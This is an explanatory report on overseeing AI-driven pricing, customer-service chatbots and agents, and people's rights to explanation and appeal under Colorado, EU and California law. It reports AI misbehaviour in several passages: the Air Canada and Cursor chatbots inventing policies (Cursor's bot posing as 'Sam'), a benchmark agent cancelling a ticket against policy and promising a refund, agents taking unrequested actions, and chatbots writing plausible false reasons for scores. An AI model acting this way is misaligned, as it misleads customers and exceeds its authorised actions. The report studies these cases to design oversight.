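Colorado's SB 26-189 regulates automated decisions more broadly than these laws but covers few prices. It covers a differentiated price only if that price is reasonably likely to limit, delay, deny or fundamentally alter someone's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services.

The law would probably cover a lender whose software quotes an applicant an unaffordable interest rate, but it might not cover one whose software quotes a slightly raised rate that the applicant can easily pay. Groceries, flights, hotel rooms and taxi rides fall outside the seven fields, so a shopper who pays 23% more for cornflakes gets no notice or human review under this law, even if the shop used personal data to set the price. The law also excludes advertising, search and differentiated product recommendations,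 so it would probably exempt the shop that shows new parents its most expensive thermometers first.

Housing is on the list, but the law covers only decisions about an individual that use personal data. Software that calculates a rent from competitors' data and offers it to every applicant makes a decision about the apartment rather than the applicant. Colorado's price clause would therefore probably not cover the conduct alleged in the RealPage case, even though that conduct could affect far more tenants than a single personalised rent.

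Legislators considered a separate ban on surveillance pricing in 2025. Groundwork Collaborative reports that the bill's sponsors asked the committee not to advance it after strong opposition from industry.

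## Oversight of automated customer communication

An automated reply can contain a promise the firm never intended to make, and firms have no equivalent of a price ceiling to limit the wording of replies.

How much checking a system needs depends largely on what it can do by itself. Some software drafts replies for an employee to send. A chatbot answers customers directly but can't change their accounts. An AI agent can also issue refunds, cancel bookings or change account details.

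### Drafts that an employee sends

With a drafting assistant, an employee reads the customer's message and a suggested reply, then sends, edits or discards the draft. This is prior review of every message and, like any prior review, it is open to automation bias. Employees can check a draft quickly only if the screen shows the policy it relies on. A supervisor can also read a sample of the drafts that employees sent unchanged.

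Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an assistant of this kind in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), using records from 5,172 support staff at a company that sells business software. The company gave staff the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled staff worked faster and the quality of their work improved. The most experienced and skilled staff got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often.

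This is good evidence that drafting helps newer staff. It doesn't show how many wrong drafts they caught, because nobody had marked the drafts as right or wrong. The small decline among the best staff may mean that they sometimes accepted a reply worse than the one they would have written. A firm that raises its targets by 15% to match the gain leaves staff less time to check drafts.

### Chatbots that answer alone

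If a chatbot answers customers on its own, people have to check its work before and after the conversation. The usual first control is to restrict its answers to approved sources. The software searches the firm's policies and help pages for relevant passages, gives them to a language model, and instructs it to answer only from them. If the search finds nothing relevant, the chatbot should either tell the customer it can't answer or transfer them to a person.

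Someone has to keep a chatbot's sources correct and consistent, because it can repeat outdated information from them. Even with instructions, the model can combine two passages wrongly or invent something plausible to fill a gap.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims dispute decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page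 stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November and emailed the airline over the next few months. In February 2023, an employee reviewed a screenshot of the chat and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

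Air Canada offered three defences:

- It could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.
- Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page.
- The terms of its tariff, the airline's standard contract, protected it.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected all three arguments. He took the first to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He rejected the second because the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. He rejected the third because the airline never produced the relevant part of the tariff.

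Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and it failed to do so. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to equal the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. The tribunal's calculation contains two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.

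Business Law Today notes that the Air Canada ruling was not a court decision. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on firms' liability for pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked. Commentators often treat the case as an example of AI inventing a policy, but a scripted chatbot with an outdated answer could have made the same mistake. Either way, an employee who compared the answer with the page it linked to would have seen the contradiction.

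### The Cursor support bot

In April 2025, the AI support bot for Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, told a user about a policy that did not exist. Some users had found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, the bot replied that each subscription covered only one device as a security measure. The reply was signed "Sam" and did not make clear that it came from an AI system.

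Ars Technica reported that the message spread on Reddit and Hacker News, where several customers said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a company co-founder, apologised and explained that a change meant to make sessions more secure had caused the logouts. The company refunded the customer and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

Approved sources are little help with a fault that nobody at the firm has written about yet. Support should have told the customer that it didn't know why the logouts were happening. A firm can watch for a sudden cluster of messages about a new issue and hold automated replies about it until an employee has looked into it.

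### Agents that can refund, cancel or change an account

A firm can limit an agent's actions by putting a rule in its instructions, which the model will usually follow, or by making the booking or payment system reject any action that breaks the rule. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline*, which reports tests of AI models as airline support agents, includes an example that shows why the second is safer. A simulated customer asked to cancel a basic economy ticket bought more than 24 hours earlier without insurance, which the airline's policy did not allow. GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, looked up the booking, cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another run, it refused the same request. A check in the booking system would have blocked the cancellation every time.

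Firms can't turn every rule into such a check. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline whose software rejects a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile. But the agent itself has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for, which depends on membership status and cabin class. Real booking systems leave similar judgements to staff.

A firm can require an employee's approval for larger refunds. Suppose an automated agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day, of which 900 are for less than $50. If it wrongly pays 3% of those 900, at an average of $20 each, the firm loses $540 a day. Having employees review all 900 for two minutes each would take 30 hours, which costs $600 at $20 an hour. The firm would therefore do better to let the agent pay the small refunds and have an employee review the 100 large ones.

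A limit on each refund doesn't protect the firm if thousands of customers discover the same loophole, so the firm also needs a limit on the daily total. Neither limit protects customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal costs the firm nothing and doesn't require approval. Someone therefore has to review a sample of refusals separately.

Agents can also do more than the customer asked. *τ-knowledge*, a paper from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, reports that many models carried out a customer's request correctly but then took an extra action, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card. A confirmation screen that lists each action before it takes effect would let the customer stop any they didn't request.

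### When to pass a customer to a person

The simplest trigger for escalation to a person is the customer's request. An always-visible button for making that request works better than having the model infer whether the customer really wants a person.

Companies have little reason to rely on low confidence alone to trigger escalation to a person, because agents are poor judges of their own answers. The results in Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* include a measure of how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The median of the 13 agents was 0.53 and the best was 0.75. These figures are rough, since the test had only 26 tasks.

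Other warning signs are easier to observe, such as a search that finds no approved source, a customer who asks the same question twice, or an action that fails repeatedly. In another of OpenRouter's examples, an agent proposed a split payment that didn't add up to the ticket price. The booking system rejected it, and the agent tried the identical payment dozens of times until the test reached its 200-step limit. A rule to escalate after the second identical error would have stopped the retries almost immediately.

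A firm can also list topics that always go to a person, such as fraud, medical emergencies and deaths. Such a list alone might not have helped Moffatt, who spoke to an Air Canada employee by phone on the day of the first booking. The employee said that each flight would cost about $380 at the bereavement rate, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying for that rate after travel. Staff who take over a case should get the transcript so they can correct what the chatbot has told the customer.

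Escalation also needs enough staff. If 8% of 10,000 daily conversations go to a person and each takes ten minutes, the firm needs about 133 hours of staff time a day. Firms often judge an automated service by the share of cases it closes without a person, which gives managers a reason to make escalation difficult. A customer who gives up counts as a success on that measure. Firms could find some of these failures by counting the customers who come back with the same problem within a week.

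### What a sample of transcripts can find

Suppose a chatbot makes a serious mistake in ten of its 10,000 conversations a day. A supervisor who spends 15 hours reading 300 random transcripts, at three minutes each, has only about a 26% chance of seeing any of the ten.

The supervisor would probably find more mistakes per hour by reading conversations that led to a complaint, a large refund or a second request to speak to a person. The supervisor would still need a smaller random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

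Companies may be tempted to skip reading transcripts because of the cost. In OpenRouter's airline test, one model succeeded on 77.9% of tasks at about 1.5 cents per task. If a supervisor paid $20 an hour spends three minutes reading each transcript, the review costs $1, more than 60 times as much as the conversation.

### How tests measure reliability

A firm can test an agent on simulated customers before launch. The best-known tests for this are the τ-bench family, which Sierra began publishing in 2024. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent gets the company's policy and a set of tools for looking up and changing records. At the end, the software compares the company's database with the correct result and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed.

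In one shopping task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and the agent's messages contain both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass without getting the customer's confirmation, even when the policy requires it.

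A single attempt at each task doesn't show whether an agent is consistent, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. If the agent tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the formula gives the share of those choices in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, its pass^1 is 75%, its pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, and its pass^8 is 0.

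If attempts were independent and every task equally hard, an agent with a 90% chance of success on one attempt would succeed in all eight attempts (pass^8) about 43% of the time. Real agents do better than this because some tasks are much easier for them than others. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the original shopping tasks, which would imply a pass^8 of about 2%, but its measured pass^8 was about 25%.

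This difference matters for oversight because two agents that both succeed 90% of the time can need different checks. One might always fail on the same ten of 100 kinds of request. Its pass^8 would also be 90%, and the firm could send those ten kinds to a person. The other might have a 10% chance of failing on any request, so the firm couldn't separate its good answers from its bad ones by topic.

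Consistency has value only if the agent is usually right. In Princeton HAL's results, the agent with the second-highest overall reliability score was right 78.5% of the time but scored only 0.50 for consistent outcomes. Another agent scored 0.69 but was right in only 32.1% of its attempts, and was mostly failing the same tasks repeatedly.

### Scores in late 2026

Success rates vary widely with the kind of work. The airline tasks use a short policy. In the newer banking test, introduced in March in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant rules and some of the tools it needs. The average task requires information from about 19 documents and between nine and ten actions. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet may ask to freeze a card when the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it.

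| Test | Model | One attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, November 2026 (OpenRouter) | GPT-5.1 | 80.0% | – |
| Banking, March 2026 (Sierra) | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Banking, later in 2026 (Sierra) | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Banking, December 2026 (Artificial Analysis) | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – |

The latest banking score comes from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, published by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Two other models scored just over 50%. The increase since March is only approximate because Artificial Analysis and Sierra may have set up their tests differently. Artificial Analysis may also not have tested some of the newest models yet.

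These scores show the limits of relying on approved sources. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was only 39.7%. The agents applied the rules wrongly or in the wrong order.

The airline score is harder to interpret. Some tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and an agent passes them if it changes nothing. OpenRouter points out that an agent that sent every customer straight to a person would also pass these tasks. Some of the original tasks also had answer keys that contained wrong details or broke the airline's own policy. Princeton HAL kept only 26 of the 50 tasks.

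Automated agents complete fewer tasks by phone than by text chat. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that voice agents from three providers completed 26% to 38% of tasks in calls with background noise, accents and interruptions, while text agents that reason before replying completed about 85%. Voice agents often failed at the identity check, where one misheard letter in a name or email address blocked the rest of the task. A firm could avoid many of these failures by letting callers type their details, or by transferring callers to a person after a second failed check.

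### What simulated customers leave out

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 real people and used the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, on 165 shopping and airline tasks. By the test's automatic scoring, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

Simulated customers are easier to help than real ones. They tend to provide names, order numbers and dates at the start, while a real person may write only that they need help with a return. In a study where people and GPT-4o both played the customer, about 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people in 15% of theirs. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. The gap may be even larger in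 practice, because the participants hadn't really lost money or missed a flight.

The automatic scores often differed from the participants' opinions. Participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the test counted as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in about a third of those the test counted as successes. Both measures can be wrong. A customer can't see whether the agent changed the correct record, and may count a proper refusal as a failure. A firm therefore needs to check both its records and what customers think.

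A model's grades for customer conversations may not match people's. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale, so a firm that uses a model to grade its transcripts should first compare some of the grades with customers' own.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulations for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar approach at Nubank, a digital bank. The bank's team compared simulated conversations with real ones, used the simulations to choose changes to the agent, and measured how those changes affected the bank's actual results.

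### Klarna and other evidence from real customers

The payments company Klarna published some of the most widely quoted figures on automated customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that the average time to resolve a problem had dropped from 11 minutes to under two.

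In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people for flexible, remote customer-service work so that customers could always speak to a person. Klarna also kept using its automated assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people and had saved the company about $60 million.

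Both accounts could be true. The assistant probably handled mostly simple questions, which people also answer quickly, so the drop from 11 minutes to two doesn't show that it did the same work better. An average satisfaction score can also stay high while a minority with complicated problems get poor service. Klarna didn't publish results by type of problem or compare randomly chosen customers, so outsiders can't tell how much quality fell or for whom.

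Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how many staff it would need after introducing a voice bot. In 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 jobs, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that it had not properly considered everything relevant. If the bank had first waited a few months to see whether call volumes stayed lower, it would have learned that it still needed the staff before it announced any redundancies.

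In *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described complaints from bank customers who got stuck in repetitive loops with a chatbot and couldn't reach anyone who could help. These complaints show that some banks had no working route to a person for problems involving customers' money, though they don't establish how common this is.

### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

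Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of an AI system to ensure that people are told they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction with it, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A firm that has a chatbot built and offers it under its own name counts as a developer. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems did not postpone it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

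An email signed "Sam", like the one Cursor sent, would be hard to defend under this rule. In the US, the rules vary by state. Since 2019, California has banned misleading people into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something. In 2025, Maine passed a broader law on chatbots used in trade.

Disclosing that a reply is automated has limited value as a safeguard. It may prompt customers to double-check an answer, but it doesn't help them find the right one. Moffatt knew the reply came from a chatbot and still had no reason to think it was wrong.

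### Rights to reach a person

A right to reach a person is more useful to someone with an unusual problem. In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person.

EU Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, gives consumers who buy financial services at a distance the right to ask for a person when the firm uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice. They can ask before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The person must use the same language as the firm's pre-contract information. The right mainly helps customers understand what they are about to buy. Someone who later wants to dispute a charge would have to argue that their case is justified.

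Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service, passed in December 2025, covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, transport and telecoms. They may not rely on automated answering alone, and they must connect customers to a person on request. On average, they must answer 95% of calls within three minutes, which prevents them from leaving customers who ask for a person in an endless queue. Existing companies have until late December 2026 to adapt. The three-minute limit applies only to waiting time, so a company could meet it with staff who have no power to correct anything.

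The United States has no general right to reach a person in customer service. In August 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans to require banks to let callers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it did not finish the rule before the administration changed. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require firms to disclose the use of AI in customer-service calls and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. The bill does not appear to have become law.

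### When a chat amounts to a decision

Most customer-service chats fall outside laws on automated decisions. Colorado's SB 26-189 excludes "customer service triage" and "communication of decisions", among other routine processes that don't materially influence access to a covered field such as housing, insurance or financial services. For example, a chatbot is doing triage when it sends a customer to the claims department, and communicating a decision when it tells an applicant that a bank employee has already refused their loan.

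The case for exclusion is much weaker if the chat determines the outcome. If a letting company's chatbot asks prospective tenants about their income and offers viewings only to those above a threshold, it is using personal data to decide who can rent a home, even if the company calls this routine scheduling or triage. An insurer's agent that examines a claim and rejects it during the chat is also hard to exclude, because Colorado's law expressly includes claims adjudication in its definition of insurance.

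An agent that closes a customer's bank account could count too, since ending someone's access to a financial service is an adverse outcome under the law. However, if the agent freezes the account because of suspected fraud, the law's exclusion for fraud prevention may apply. The law doesn't apply to an airline agent that wrongly refuses a refund, because air travel isn't a covered field. The customer would have to rely on ordinary contract and consumer law, as Moffatt did.

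The hardest case is a wrong answer that stops someone from applying. A bank's chatbot might ask a self-employed customer about their income and then wrongly tell them they can't get a mortgage. The customer leaves without applying, and the bank has no refusal on record. The customer could argue that the chatbot determined their eligibility, while the bank could argue that it only answered a question. The bank's argument would be stronger if it had not intended the chatbot to make such decisions and the chatbot's terms of use prohibited them. To find out how often this happens, the bank would have to look for conversations about eligibility that ended without an application.

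## Explanations and appeals after an adverse decision

A rejected job applicant, unlike a customer who never applied, has a decision to contest. The applicant can in principle find out the reason, see the data behind the decision, correct any errors in that data and ask a person to decide again. Each step depends on the one before, so an applicant who gets no specific reason won't know what evidence to send.

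Colorado's SB 26-189 covers all these steps. Suppose a woman in Denver applies to be a warehouse supervisor, a job that requires 12 months of relevant experience. She has 16 months, but the employer's software misreads a date on her CV and records only four. It gives her 52 points out of 100, and the employer rejects everyone who scores below 60.

### Notice and deadlines in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly required employers to give job applicants two notices. The first comes before the employer uses the software, and a prominent link beside the application form is enough. The employer must provide the second within 30 days of rejecting the applicant. It describes the decision and the software's part in it, explains the applicant's rights, and tells her how to request more information, such as the software's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used.

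The other deadlines come from the rules that the attorney general adopted in November, which Staney reports as follows:

| Step | Time limit for the employer |
|---|---|
| Send the notice of an adverse decision | 30 days from the decision |
| Answer a request for further information | 15 days |
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days |
| Complete the human review | 45 days |

The rules changed during drafting. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, required firms to give the further information immediately to anyone who asked online or by phone, and within 10 business days to anyone who asked by post or email. Its time limits for human review were already 10 and 45 days. It also describes in some detail how a review might work, though the attorney general may have changed those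 details before adoption.

An employer that uses all the time allowed can take 75 days from the rejection to the result of a review, or 90 if the applicant waits for the further information before appealing. By then, someone else will often have started the job. The August draft required firms, where possible, to suspend an adverse outcome during the review. That would help a tenant who is about to lose a home, but few employers would hold a vacancy open for three months.

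### What makes a reason usable

If the Denver applicant learns from the notice only that she did not meet the employer's standards, she can't tell whether anyone made a mistake. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarizes a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the Colorado rules. It distinguishes a category of data, such as "employment information", from a reason, such as having four recorded months of experience when the employer requires 12. An applicant who gets a reason can dispute the record, how the employer applied its requirement, or the conclusion it drew.

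| What the employer tells her | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| She did not meet its standards | Nothing specific |
| Her employment history counted against her | Guess which part of it mattered |
| It recorded four months of experience and requires 12 | Send proof of her 16 months |
| With 12 months recorded, she would have scored 66, and the cut-off was 60 | See that a correction would change the result |

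The August draft rejected "internal standards or policies" as too vague but accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific. The accepted version is still weak by Thornhill's test, because the applicant learns which facts mattered but not what the firm had recorded or what it required. Other parts of the draft were stricter. A firm that automatically rejected someone because of a credit score of 580 had to disclose that, and a firm that rejected an applicant for missing information had to list what it needed.

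The act itself requires the employer to describe the decision and the software's role, but it doesn't mention the reasons for the decision, so applicants depend on the rules to learn those reasons.

Thornhill also distinguishes the factors that produced a score from the employer's reason for acting on it. Suppose the employer interviewed the top 240 candidates instead of using a fixed cut-off score, and the Denver applicant ranked 300th. Her recorded experience explains her low score, but she also needs to know the 240th candidate's score to tell whether a correction would have got her an interview.

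The reason given must also be true. Under the August draft, a firm broke the law if it could not accurately explain why its software had influenced a decision. This is difficult for an employer that asks a general-purpose chatbot to score CVs, because the chatbot can write a plausible reason for any score, even if that reason did not affect the score. The employer can check by changing the fact in question and scoring the CV again. If the applicant still gets 52 points with 12 months of experience, her lack of experience did not keep her below the cut-off.

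### Correcting the data

The Denver applicant can ask for instructions on how to obtain her personal data and correct factual errors in it. The act doesn't require the employer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so she can have the four months changed to 16 but can't demand a different score.

Correcting the record is of little use unless someone reconsiders the decision. The August draft therefore gave people a right to reconsideration, which required the firm to repeat the decision-making process with the corrected data and send them the result. The draft also provided that if a firm had got a fact from a data broker and had no documents to support it, the person's word was enough to establish that it was wrong.

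Correcting data doesn't help someone whose data is accurate but whose score rests on a bad inference. If the software correctly records a two-year gap in a CV and treats it as a sign of unreliability, the applicant has no factual error to correct. They need a person who will consider why the gap is there.

### What counts as meaningful human review

The act gives her "an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must also meet four conditions:

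- The reviewer considers "relevant, available primary evidence".
- The reviewer is trained to conduct the review.
- The reviewer "does not default to the system output".
- The reviewer has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors behind it.

The act doesn't define primary evidence, but the term most naturally means the material the software assessed, such as the CV, and any documents the applicant sends. A reviewer can find the mistake within a minute by opening the CV, but not from the 52 points and the figure of four months alone.

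The third condition is the hardest to check, because a low override rate can result from either a passive reviewer or an accurate tool. The definition sets no minimum override rate.

Staney reports that under the adopted rules AI "may not assist" in the review. The August draft applied its version of this ban to automated decision-making technology. The act's definition of that term excludes tools that a person uses only to summarise or translate information. If the adopted rules use the term the same way, a reviewer could still use AI to translate a letter but not to produce a second score.

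The August draft also tried to make reviewers independent. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or anyone who worked under that person. Managers were not allowed to steer the result, and firms had to protect reviewers from retaliation. Gaudeul and colleagues found a reluctance to challenge an employer in their interviews, which these protections address.

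The draft required the final answer to state the result, the kind of review and the reasons. The reasons had to address the person's own evidence, not just repeat the software's general logic. For the Denver applicant, a proper answer would state whether the reviewer accepted her 16 months and how that affected her application. If the job is no longer available, the act doesn't require the employer to offer her another one.

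### The limit on the right to a review

Colorado firms must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A firm that refuses a review on that ground must still tell people about the software and let them correct their data.

The August draft listed factors for deciding whether a review was reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether it could be undone, the value of looking at the evidence, the firm's size, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. The firm had to prove that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association, wanted to limit "basic human need" to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, which would exclude jobs even though most people pay for these things with their wages.

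Two examples in the draft show how much the kind of review matters. In the first, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because its records list rule violations but omit that an investigation cleared the tenant of some of them. Checking the software would achieve nothing, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. In the second, a shop's software refuses someone a store credit card, and the reviewer only confirms that the software worked properly and that the person's credit score was below the threshold.

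The second kind of review takes little effort but can't help someone who thinks the threshold itself is unfair. It might also not help the Denver applicant if the reviewer checked only that 52 is less than 60. Opening her CV would take the employer a few minutes, so it would be hard to call that request unreasonable. An employer might have a better case for refusing if thousands of people asked for a fresh assessment of long work samples.

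If an employer ignores her request, she can't sue under this act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of a full-time post. Enforcement is also on hold. According to the National Law Review, the court granted the pause on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general, before the governor signed the current act. Staney reports that it will last until two weeks after the judge rules in xAI's case.

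### The EU's right to an explanation

The applicant would have rights under the GDPR if the warehouse were in Vienna and its software rejected her without meaningful human involvement. Article 15 lets people ask for a copy of their data and, when a decision is solely automated, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where a firm relies on a contract or on consent to make such decisions, Article 22(3) entitles people to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The firm normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. The GDPR makes no exception for reviews that are commercially unreasonable, but its rights to an explanation and to human review apply only if the decision was solely automated, which is a narrow test.

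In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained in case C-203/22 what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her finances as inadequate. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it cited trade secrecy to avoid giving her more details.

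The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The agency could not meet this duty by sending her an algorithm or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is also the most useful kind of explanation in the Denver example, where the applicant learns that 12 months of experience would have given her 66 points.

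The court reasoned that people need to understand a decision to contest it. An accurate account of how credit scoring works in general would therefore not be enough if the woman still could not tell which of her own data had affected the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when a firm bases a decision on the system's output, even if a person made the final choice, so it could help the interviewed candidates whom Article 22 normally leaves out. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 doesn't create a right to appeal. Job applicants probably can't make much use of it until the high-risk rules apply to hiring in December 2027.

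### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

From January 2027, California will generally require businesses either to let people opt out of automated decision-making before a significant decision or to let them appeal afterwards to a person who can overturn it. A business that offers the opt-out needs another way to make decisions about people who use it. Offering appeals will be cheaper for most businesses, because only people with a bad result have reason to appeal.

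An opt-out also requires applicants to choose before they know how the software would treat them, and they may worry that refusing it will make them look difficult or delay their application. With an appeal, they can see the decision first, but then they have to get it overturned.

In hiring, applicants may get neither an explanation nor an appeal. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, the requirement doesn't apply if the business uses the software solely to assess someone's ability to perform for a hiring decision, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Many developers would describe their screening tools that way. The employer is the first to judge whether its tool works, though it rarely knows how rejected applicants would have performed.

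A Californian applicant can still ask what the software was for, how it processed her information, what it produced and how the employer used the result. She might learn that it recorded four months of experience instead of 16, but have no right under these rules to make anyone reconsider. The hiring exception doesn't cover dismissals, and SB 947 will also apply to them.

### Suspended accounts on work platforms

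The EU's Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps stronger rights than any of these laws give job applicants. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. If an automated system made or supported such a decision, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day it takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise and properly supported answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that isn't possible, pay adequate compensation.

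The short deadlines make sense because a suspended driver loses income every day. Under Colorado's 45-day limit, a driver who usually earns $150 a day, five days a week, could lose nearly $5,000 before getting an answer. Colorado's law may not cover that driver, however, because its employment provisions apply to work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so those in any country that missed the deadline will have to wait for its legislation.

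| Law | Explanation | Human reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The decision and the software's role, without a request | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| GDPR | How the software used the person's data, on request | On request, for solely automated decisions based on a contract or consent |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | None |
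| California's ADMT rules | How the software worked and what it produced, on request | An opt-out or an appeal, but often neither in hiring |
| Platform Work Directive | Written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect | On request, with an answer within two weeks |

### How many people appeal, and how many succeed

Employers rarely publish how many rejected applicants ask for a review or how many of those requests succeed. Colorado's act won't provide these figures, because it requires the attorney general to report on enforcement but doesn't require firms to report their appeals.

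The closest large set of figures comes from US health insurance, but the comparison is limited because these denials concern payment or treatment, not jobs, and software did not make all of them. The figures are from KFF, a health-policy research organisation. The first row covers plans bought on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. The second covers requests for approval before treatment under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover mostly older people.

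| US health insurance, 2023 | Denials appealed | Appeals that changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace plans | Under 1% | 44% |
| Medicare Advantage, approval before treatment | 11.7% | 81.7% |

Multiplying the two rates shows that appeals changed nearly 10% of the Medicare Advantage denials but less than half a percent of the marketplace ones. A patient who is waiting for treatment has a strong reason to appeal, and a doctor's office can often do the work, while someone who receives a $90 bill months after a blood test may just pay it. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Medicare Advantage insurers made more than 20 times as many mistakes.

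The success rates don't measure the error rates either. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so an 82% success rate doesn't mean that insurers should have approved 82% of all the treatment they refused. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends a document that the insurer had never seen, so the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

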